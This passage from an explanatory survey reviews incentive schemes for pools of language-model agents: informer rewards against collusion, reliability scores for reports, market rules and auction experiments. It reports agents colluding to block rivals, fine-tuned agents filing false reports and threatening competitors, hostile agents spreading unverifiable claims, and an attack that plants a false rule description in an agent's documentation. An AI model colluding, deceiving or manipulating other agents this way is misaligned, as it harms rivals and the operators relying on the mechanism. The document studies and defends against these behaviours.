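Colluders could require each member to put up collateral that it would lose for reporting. Collateral above $(n-1)D$ would cancel the reward. Liu and colleagues respond by hiding the informer's identity. The informer signs its report with a ring signature, which proves that someone in a group signed a message without revealing who, and collects the reward at a one-time address. The other colluders then can't tell whose collateral to take.

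Colluders may be able to punish an informer without identifying it. Each could post collateral to a smart contract that destroys all of it as soon as the pool confiscates any member's deposit. With three colluders and deposits of 1,000 dollars, the informer's reward is 2,000 dollars, so collateral of 2,500 dollars each would leave the informer 500 dollars worse off even if it stayed anonymous. The collateral costs the colluders little if nobody reports, because they get it back. In a group of two, anonymity doesn't protect the informer, since the other member knows who reported.

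An agent could also accuse honest rivals to collect their deposits. To prevent this, an informer must put down a second deposit, equal to $D$, and loses it if the manager of the system rejects the report. This deters false reports only if the manager rarely accepts them. Suppose the manager accepts a false report with probability $\varepsilon$. An agent that falsely accuses $n-1$ rivals of belonging to a ring with it gains $(n-1)D$ if the report is accepted and loses $D$ otherwise, so the accusation is profitable on average when $\varepsilon$ is above $1/n$. For a claimed ring of five, with four innocent rivals accused, that threshold is 20%.

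Finally, a colluder could take its share of the profits and report the others afterwards, so the scheme pays nothing for reports that arrive after the damage has begun. The manager confirms an early report by watching whether the accused carry out the plan. If the accused suspect a report and call off the plan, the pool avoids the damage but the informer loses its deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that the informer would then receive the collateral of the members who withdrew. This works only if the colluders have set up collateral and honour its terms in favour of the agent that betrayed them.

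#### Results with language models

The main simulation had ten agents, of which two to five colluded. When two colluders blocked the other agents' way, the share of completed tasks fell from 70.5% to 62.3%. It returned to 70.5% when one of them reported the collusion. But the researchers arranged for one colluder to report in every such run, so the result measures the effect of reporting, not the agents' willingness to report.

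In a separate test, language models decided whether to collude, and without deposits they always did. At the least random setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 2,000. At the most random setting, all three models' collusion rates came close to zero only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000. At a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. Without a reward for informers, DeepSeek still colluded in 53% of cases at a deposit of 4,000, a higher rate than at some smaller deposits.

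The researchers also had language models control a small robot car and two robot arms that competed to pick up two red blocks. One arm offered the car a share of its profits to block the other arm, and the car invited both arms to bid for its help. After the researchers introduced deposits and rewards, the agents announced that they wouldn't collude, and some looked for others to report.

#### The manager

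Liu and colleagues assume that the manager is honest, on the grounds that a dishonest one could damage the system without any help. But a manager who wouldn't sabotage the system openly might still reject an inconvenient report. The smart contract doesn't prevent this, because it carries out the manager's verdict without checking it.

The payments also give the manager a reason to reject true reports. Suppose one of five colluders reports the other four, and every deposit is 1,000 dollars. If the manager accepts the report, it breaks even, because the confiscated deposits cover the informer's reward. If it rejects the report, it keeps the informer's 1,000 dollars, and the four accused would pay it up to 4,000 more to save their deposits. By Tirole's rule, the manager would need about 5,000 dollars for accepting a true report, but the confiscated deposits have already gone to the informer.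 Sending the deposits from rejected reports to someone else would remove the manager's 1,000-dollar gain but not the possible 4,000 dollars in bribes.

### False reports against rivals

Agents may file false reports even when nobody pays for them, because removing a competitor benefits the agent that reports it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in three simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. Agents advertised products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished in a shared lake. Each simulation had rules of conduct, and any agent could report another for breaking them. Under the simplest system, one report permanently removed the accused agent.

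Half of the agents were meant to misbehave. In one version, the researchers had fine-tuned (further trained) these agents on bad advice and insecure code. None of that training concerned advertising, fishing or reports. The other half had similar training on good advice and secure code.

In the advertising and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents broke more rules and filed many more false reports. The system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. Some of the badly trained agents wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a competitor, and a few threatened competitors in messages. In the fishing simulation, most of the badly trained agents' reports were accurate. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offenders.

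The obvious improvement is to have a small language model check each report before removing any agent. False reporters can still try again without penalty, so a stricter version removes an agent whose report fails the check. But this also removes honest agents that make one mistake.

Ye and Steinhardt instead give each agent a reliability score that depends on its past reports. With $v$ confirmed and $f$ rejected reports, the basic score is

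$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}$$

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When agents report another agent, the system adds up the reporters' scores and runs a check only if the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same agent.

An agent can exploit the basic score by mixing true reports with false ones. The improved version makes each false report cost more than the last:

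$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k\,(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

Here $k$ sets how heavily false reports count. The table is for an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports, and the last two columns use $k = 3$.

| Reports so far | Basic score | Each false report counts triple | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 true, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 true, 5 false | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
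| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

After five reports of each kind, two reports from such agents still trigger a check under the basic score, while escalating penalties raise the number needed to six.

The best system caught the same share of offenders as removing an agent after any report, but removed half the share of well-behaved agents. The next table rates each system by how well it removed offenders without removing others. Higher scores are better, and removing agents at random would score 1. In the last column, the prompt explicitly told the bad agents to abuse the reporting system.

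| System | Advertising, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Basic score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Escalating penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

The escalating penalty came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings that Ye and Steinhardt tested, but it was far behind the best system in some of them. When agents constantly file false reports, removing those agents works much better than ignoring them. In the fishing simulation with fine-tuned agents, the basic score did better than the escalating penalty, perhaps because most reports there were accurate and a harsh penalty for mistakes discarded useful information. In 4 of the 12 settings, the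 escalating penalty also needed more checking than a system that checks every report, by up to 71%.

An agent can also sell its good record. With $k = 3$, an agent with ten confirmed reports and no rejected ones has a score of 0.92. One false report lowers it to 0.75, which is still high enough for the agent's report alone to trigger a check. B could pay such an agent to accuse A, although the accusation would also have to get past the checker. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could target the language model that does the checking, but their tests don't cover such attacks.

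### A market under eight sets of rules

All of these schemes punish agents after they misbehave or plan to. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several kinds of punishment with a rule that makes cheating impossible. Its market had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each told to care only about its own utility. Each agent could produce one of three goods, losing 1 utility per unit produced, and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two, so it had to trade. When another agent proposed a swap, it could take the goods and send nothing back.

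The market ran for 200 rounds under each set of rules. After round 50, the researchers added 4 programs that always cheated. They added 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150, so by the end 16 of the 34 participants were cheats. The table gives the average honest agent's total utility.

| Rules | How they work | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade, free of charge | 1,556 |
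| Changing partners | Agents see reputation scores, drop partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program detects suspicious patterns, warns, fines 2, 4 and then 6, and finally suspends | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Agents can warn one another | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays its partner 6 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 1,105 |
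| Complaints | Filing costs 1; the guilty pay 5 and victims get 3; a false complaint costs 2 more | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent spends 1 to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Mediation did best because neither side can withhold its goods once both hand a trade to the mediator, so there is nothing to punish. It costs nothing and takes a single step, and agents used it for 58% of their trades. Contracts required several steps, and agents completed less than a quarter as many trades under them as with messages alone. Agents also broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

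Ng and Shen attribute the poor results of complaints and private punishment to agents' reluctance to use them. A victim gains only 2 after the fee if a complaint succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so filing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. An agent that punishes a cheat bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. Reluctance can't be the whole explanation, though, because if agents had ignored these options, the market should have done about as well as with messages alone. In the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, honest agents earned 206 with complaints and 189 with private punishment, compared with 318 with messages alone. Agents may have used the penalties against one another, or the threat of penalties may have discouraged trade.

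The researchers then tried to break the mediated market with hostile language-model agents, whose instructions they rewrote five times. In the strongest version, the attackers sent 1,099 private messages that mentioned a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also made 766 proposals designed to waste honest agents' goods and attention. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the first 50 rounds of the attack, and honest agents' total utility fell by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350.

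Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it. The first version of the attack appeared to raise utility by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that those attackers accidentally helped the market by trading, but each figure comes from a single run, so differences of this size could also be chance. They didn't run the strongest attack against the other rules, so it is unknown how mediation compares with those rules under that attack.

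### What each scheme depends on

| Scheme | Evidence | Identity | Money | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded supervisor | Records it can hide but not forge | The supervisor must be independent of those it watches | A reward as large as the biggest bribe | Someone who verifies the records |
| Deposits and informers | Proof of a plan before it does damage | Less important, since every name needs a deposit | Large deposits from all agents | A manager who decides which reports are true |
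| Reliability scores | Conduct that a checker can read | Lasting names, or agents can reset their scores | None | A checker that attackers can't fool |
| Mediation | Terms that a program can carry out | Hardly matters for a mediated trade | The goods themselves, handed over in advance | The mediator |

Mediation needs the least trust between agents, but it suits only exchanges that a program can complete. A mediator can swap GPU-hours for credits, but it can't check the quality of a cleaned dataset. Ng and Shen's mediator was part of the simulation, so nobody could bribe it. A mediator that carries out any agreed trade would also make bribes safer, because it could hold agent A's money and release it to agent B once B has bid zero.

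Rewards for informers are better suited to that kind of bribe. When A offers B 3 dollars to bid zero for the GPU slot, a regulator that watches only the bids can't detect the bribe, because B's bid looks the same as that of an agent with no job to run. Only A and B know about the offer. A can save at most 8 dollars by keeping B out, so if B earns more than 8 dollars by reporting the offer, buying B's silence would cost A more than it saves. The pool could pay the reward from A's deposit. Some agents might report even without a reward, as most models did in Wang's audit experiment when a client hinted at a job offer. But B has to prove that the offer came from A, for example with a message carrying A's digital signature, since B could easily forge an unsigned message to collect the reward.

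## Whether language models respond to incentive rules as theory assumes

A reward for exposing A's offer works only if B recognises that reporting pays more than the bribe. Most of the other defences also depend on the agents' judgment. A second-price auction, for example, reveals bidders' true values only if they see that bidding those values is their best strategy, or happen to bid them anyway. Researchers have tested language models in several mechanisms for which theory gives the best strategy.

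### Sealed bids and rising clocks

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with three bidders that all used the same model. The prompt gave each bidder a random value and told it to maximise its expected profit. The best bid in a second-price auction is the bidder's value, while the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction with three bidders is two thirds of that value.

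The table shows how far bids were from the theoretical bid on average, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The figures for people are approximate because they were reconstructed from published summaries of laboratory experiments. In the last two rows, part of each bidder's value was the same for all three bidders.

| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
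|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Rising clock, related values | 3.5 | no bids | too few bids | 0.8 | 5.7 | too few bids |

The sealed-bid figures come from 270 to 291 bids for GPT-4o and about 90 for each of the other models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, like people, came much closer to the theoretical bid in the second-price auction, where that bid equals the bidder's value. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the theoretical amount in both auctions. Llama-3-8B did badly in both, and worse in the second-price auction.

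Small bidding errors often make no difference to the bidder in a second-price auction. If A bid 9% below its value of 300 dollars for the GPU block, it would still beat B's 240 and pay the same price. If it bid 55% below, it would bid 135 and lose the block. The direction of the errors also affects the pool, because underbidding lowers the price the winner pays. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too little in second-price auctions, while people mostly bid too much.

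In a clock auction, the price rises in steps, and each bidder only has to decide whether to stay in. The last bidder left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. The best strategy is still to bid truthfully, by staying in until the price reaches what the item is worth to the bidder. The clock format cut GPT-4o's average error from 10.7% to 0.8%. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) also found that clocks improved bidding in four families of models.

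GPT-5-mini, however, never completed a clock auction, the format that people find easiest, even though it bid best in sealed auctions. It wrote the right strategy at the start but didn't go through the steps, so its runs produced no bids.

Shah and colleagues also kept the sealed second-price auction but changed only its description, telling bidders to think of their bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising clock auction. This brought the bids of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku closer to their true values but didn't help Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose bids were already fairly close.

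Models did worse when the item was worth the same to everyone but no bidder knew its value. This could happen in a GPU pool if the value of a block depended on next month's chip prices. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate then tends to win and pay too much, so bidding one's own estimate is a mistake. Even GPT-5-mini was off in these auctions by an average of 15% under second-price rules and 30% under first-price rules.

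### A VCG auction for agent protocols

For a single item, the VCG mechanism is the same as a second-price auction. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, wrote such an auction as message formats for the Agent2Agent protocol and tested it on two small models. Three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90.

| Model | Item went to the right agent | Winner bid exactly 90 | Range of winning bids |
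|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75 to 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |

Llama 3.1 8B's errors did no harm here because its lowest winning bid was well above 65, but they would have mattered if the values had been closer. If the runner-up had valued the item at 85, a bid of 75 would have lost, and the agent would have missed a gain of 5. If a rival had valued it at 95, a bid of 100 would have won at a loss of 5. A pool that checked only whether the right agent won would not have detected any difference between the models.

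The experiment also shows how a theoretically sound auction can go wrong in practice. In the first run, a program recorded the first number in each reply as the bid, but Llama 4 Scout often numbered the steps of its reasoning, so the program could mistake a step number for a bid. The model seemed to bid untruthfully until Albayaydh and Zhao fixed the program. In a live auction, the same fault could have given the item to the wrong agent.

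In a different task, three agents had to agree on who would do which of five jobs. They had to settle on exactly the same assignment within six rounds and write it in a strict format, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. The researchers suspect the procedure was too hard for the model, but they couldn't check because they hadn't saved the conversations.

### Matching without money

Some pools assign slots using agents' rankings of them instead of prices. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five rules of this kind and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Five agents ranked five possible partners, such as job seekers ranking companies, and every agent knew all the true preferences. The models were GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study ran 100 trials for each combination of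 rule, model, scenario and preferences.

Under deferred acceptance, each job seeker applies to its first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until the rejections stop. If the job seekers rank honestly, the result is stable, meaning that no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

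Under random serial dictatorship, the job seekers choose one at a time in a random order. Under top trading cycles, they can trade the priority that companies give them. With honest rankings, both rules are efficient for the job seekers, meaning that no other assignment would make one job seeker better off without making another worse off. All three rules are strategyproof for the job seekers.

| Rule | Goal | How often the agents achieved it |
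|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Stable | At least 86% of trials in every setting |
| Random serial dictatorship | Efficient | At least 99% in every setting |
| Top trading cycles | Efficient | Mostly 80 to 100%, but below 50% in some settings |
| Free negotiation with random partners | Stable | At most 60% in any setting |
| Free negotiation with random partners | Efficient | At most 46% in any setting |

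The rules generally did better than leaving the agents to negotiate, but the results for top trading cycles show that agents sometimes misunderstood their interests. This rule is always efficient when agents rank honestly, so every inefficient trial must have involved at least one false ranking. Because the rule is strategyproof, an agent can't have gained by submitting a false ranking.

An agent that misreports its preferences to play safe can leave itself and others worse off. For example, suppose agent A has priority for the night GPU slot but prefers the morning, while agent B has priority for the morning slot but prefers the night. They swap if both rank the slots honestly, but if A ranks the night slot first to be safe, it keeps that slot and both agents get their second choice.

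All the settings below 50% used the job-market scenario. The high-school and nursery scenarios had the same rules and preferences and differed only in the prompt's names for the market and its participants, so those names alone seem to have affected the results.

In the human experiment that Hoshino and colleagues use for comparison, 45 to 55% of participants ranked their options honestly under deferred acceptance, and 65 to 70% did under a variant that improves efficiency but isn't strategyproof. The models were honest more often than people under both rules. Top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, didn't always produce more honesty from the models than the variant did, so their honesty didn't depend closely on whether it was the best strategy. A model may just repeat the preferences in its prompt. That is the best strategy under a strategyproof rule, but it doesn't show that the model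 understands the rule. A model that reports honestly by default may also be easier to persuade to misreport.

When *Engineering Simplicity* tested a procedure that breaks the ranking into simpler questions, models still got 1 to 8% of their decisions wrong.

### Low bids in the Kelly mechanism

Under the Kelly mechanism, each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the resource proportional to that bid. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested the mechanism with agents running on Gemini Pro. The amounts below are scaled up so that two agents each value the whole resource at 200 dollars.

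| Bids | Agents' gains | Pool's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 (equilibrium) | 50 and 50 | 100 |
| 10 and 20 | 57 and 113 | 30 |
| 10 and 10 | 90 and 90 | 20 |

When the researchers told the agents in the prompt to consider only the current round, the agents settled on the equilibrium. For a ten-round game, the researchers explained in the prompt how everyone gains if all bids fall together, and advised each agent to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents did so, and in three successive runs their gains approached the highest possible total.

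The prompt recommended this collusion, so it was not spontaneous, but the agents still had to pass up a larger immediate gain to sustain it. Against a bid of 10 dollars, an agent could gain about 121 dollars in one round by bidding 35, compared with 90 by matching. An attacker who could add the same advice to every bidder's prompt might cut the pool's revenue by up to 80% without paying any bribes.

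The agents were less predictable with other prompts. When the prompt covered several rounds but left out the advice, they changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. When it didn't mention the number of rounds, their play was unstable. In games with more than two agents, they cooperated if they could see each other's choices but behaved somewhat erratically if they saw only the total, even though a fully rational agent needs only the total to work out its best reply. Hiding individual bids might therefore hinder collusion in a pool but also make bidding less reliable. Yao and colleagues report only a few runs, so these patterns are tentative.

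### Payments, penalties and advice

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a mechanism is described only in text. It used 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as an arms race between two countries, based on six simple games. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Fifteen models recommended an action for each side, and in 39% of cases their recommendations did not lead to the outcome with the highest total payoff.

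For six of the models, the researchers then added a few sentences describing one of five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What the added text stated | Does it change the agent's own payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will take a certain action | No |
| Contract | A contract binds the other side to that action | No |
| Penalties | Both sides pay a penalty if they deviate | Yes |
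| Side payment | The other side will pay the agent to take the action | Yes |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends the action | No |

The mediator raised the share of best outcomes the most, by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In an earlier version of the study, with 2,009 scenarios and eight models, all five mechanisms raised the share, by amounts ranging from 13 points for contracts to 18 for the mediator. The large differences between versions suggest that the size of these effects depends heavily on the scenarios and models.

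Some of the mediator's success is consistent with theory. If two agents only need to make the same choice, they can use a recommendation to settle on one. But in a prisoner's dilemma, advice doesn't make defection any less profitable, so models that change their answer there are responding to the advice itself or to the mediator's reputation.

In the earlier version, agents offered a side payment missed the best outcome in at least 23% of scenarios, even though the standard wording stated that the paid action would be more profitable than any alternative. The wording gave no amount, so the models may not have treated the promise as credible.

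Contracts and messages made outcomes worse in games of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both get their worst outcome if neither does. Theory predicts this, because an agent that knows the other side has to give way does best by standing firm.

Cobben and colleagues worded each mechanism in four ways: conversationally, formally, with a stress on reliability and with an appeal to morality. In the earlier version of the study, they describe the improvements from rewording as modest. Replacing the story with a table of payoffs had a far greater effect. Across the 14 models they tested this way, both sides cooperated in about 50% of prisoner's dilemmas with the story and 3% with the table. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell from 98% to zero.

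The payoffs were the same, but the stories also gave the models moral reasons to cooperate, such as the danger of autonomous weapons. The change in behaviour may therefore be rational, but it still means a designer can't predict a model's choice from the payoffs alone.

The order of the options also mattered. In games where two agents had to pick the same option without communicating, shuffling the order reduced their success rate by 3 to 21 percentage points, apparently because many pairs had relied on both agents choosing the first option.

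### Attacks on the description of a rule

An attacker usually can't change an auction's code, but may be able to change what an agent reads about it. Suppose A and B are bidding in a second-price auction, and B gets a false sentence into the documentation A reads, saying that "the winner pays its own bid". The auction is still strategyproof, but A treats it as first-price and bids two thirds of its value, or 200 dollars instead of 300. B wins with its honest bid of 240, pays 200 and gains 40 dollars. A gains nothing, instead of the 60 dollars it would have gained by bidding 300.

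The mediator result suggests that a message from a supposedly neutral expert could persuade an agent to bid low, without the attacker lying about the rule or offering the agent anything. Wording also affects how models respond to corrupt offers, since some models that refused a secret advantage described as unfair accepted it when the wording was neutral. None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could search for the wording that does the most damage to a particular mechanism. The negotiation attacks that improved through practice suggest that such a search would be worth trying.

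Strategyproof rules are easier to protect from manipulation, largely regardless of how well models understand them, because an ordinary program can submit the truthful bid, as it could for an agent that had used up its token budget. Messages can't persuade that program to bid untruthfully. The model only has to estimate what the block is worth, though an attacker could still target the estimate, for instance with a false report that a method that needs fewer resources makes the job unnecessary. A first-price auction or the Kelly mechanism is harder to protect this way because the program would also need a forecast of the other bids, which attackers could try to manipulate too.

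### Theory as a guide, or tests for every model

This evidence could mean that language models are rational enough for theory to guide design. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in sealed auctions when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, and deferred acceptance was far more stable than free negotiation with random partners. Even some apparent failures, such as the effect of contracts in the game of chicken, fit the theory. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

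The opposite reading is that a designer has to test each rule on each model. Two Llama models behaved very differently in the same auction, and GPT-5-mini couldn't complete the clock auction. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that an operator who switches models could change how agents respond to incentives without anyone noticing. Most of these experiments also paired copies of the same model, which can give misleading results. In Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best outcome 88% of the time with a copy of itself, but only 67% of the time with other models.

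The second reading is safer for anyone running a pool, although theory still helps in deciding which rules to test. A rule that rewards lying is unsafe however skilled the agents are. Better reasoning can also help attackers. An agent that understands a reporting rule may use it to remove honest rivals, and one that understands a second-price auction will see that a losing bidder can take payment for not bidding.

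Testing whether a model bids truthfully is fairly cheap. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o for less than $400. Llama 4 Scout bid truthfully in 30 out of 30 trials, but that is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 12%, or three or four nights a month in a nightly auction. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 370 truthful bids in a row, which would cost less than $150 at GPT-4o's rate. Those bids would have to cover many different values, whereas the winner's value in the Llama test was always 90. The pool would also have to repeat the test after every change of model or prompt, and the result would still apply only to the wordings it had tried.
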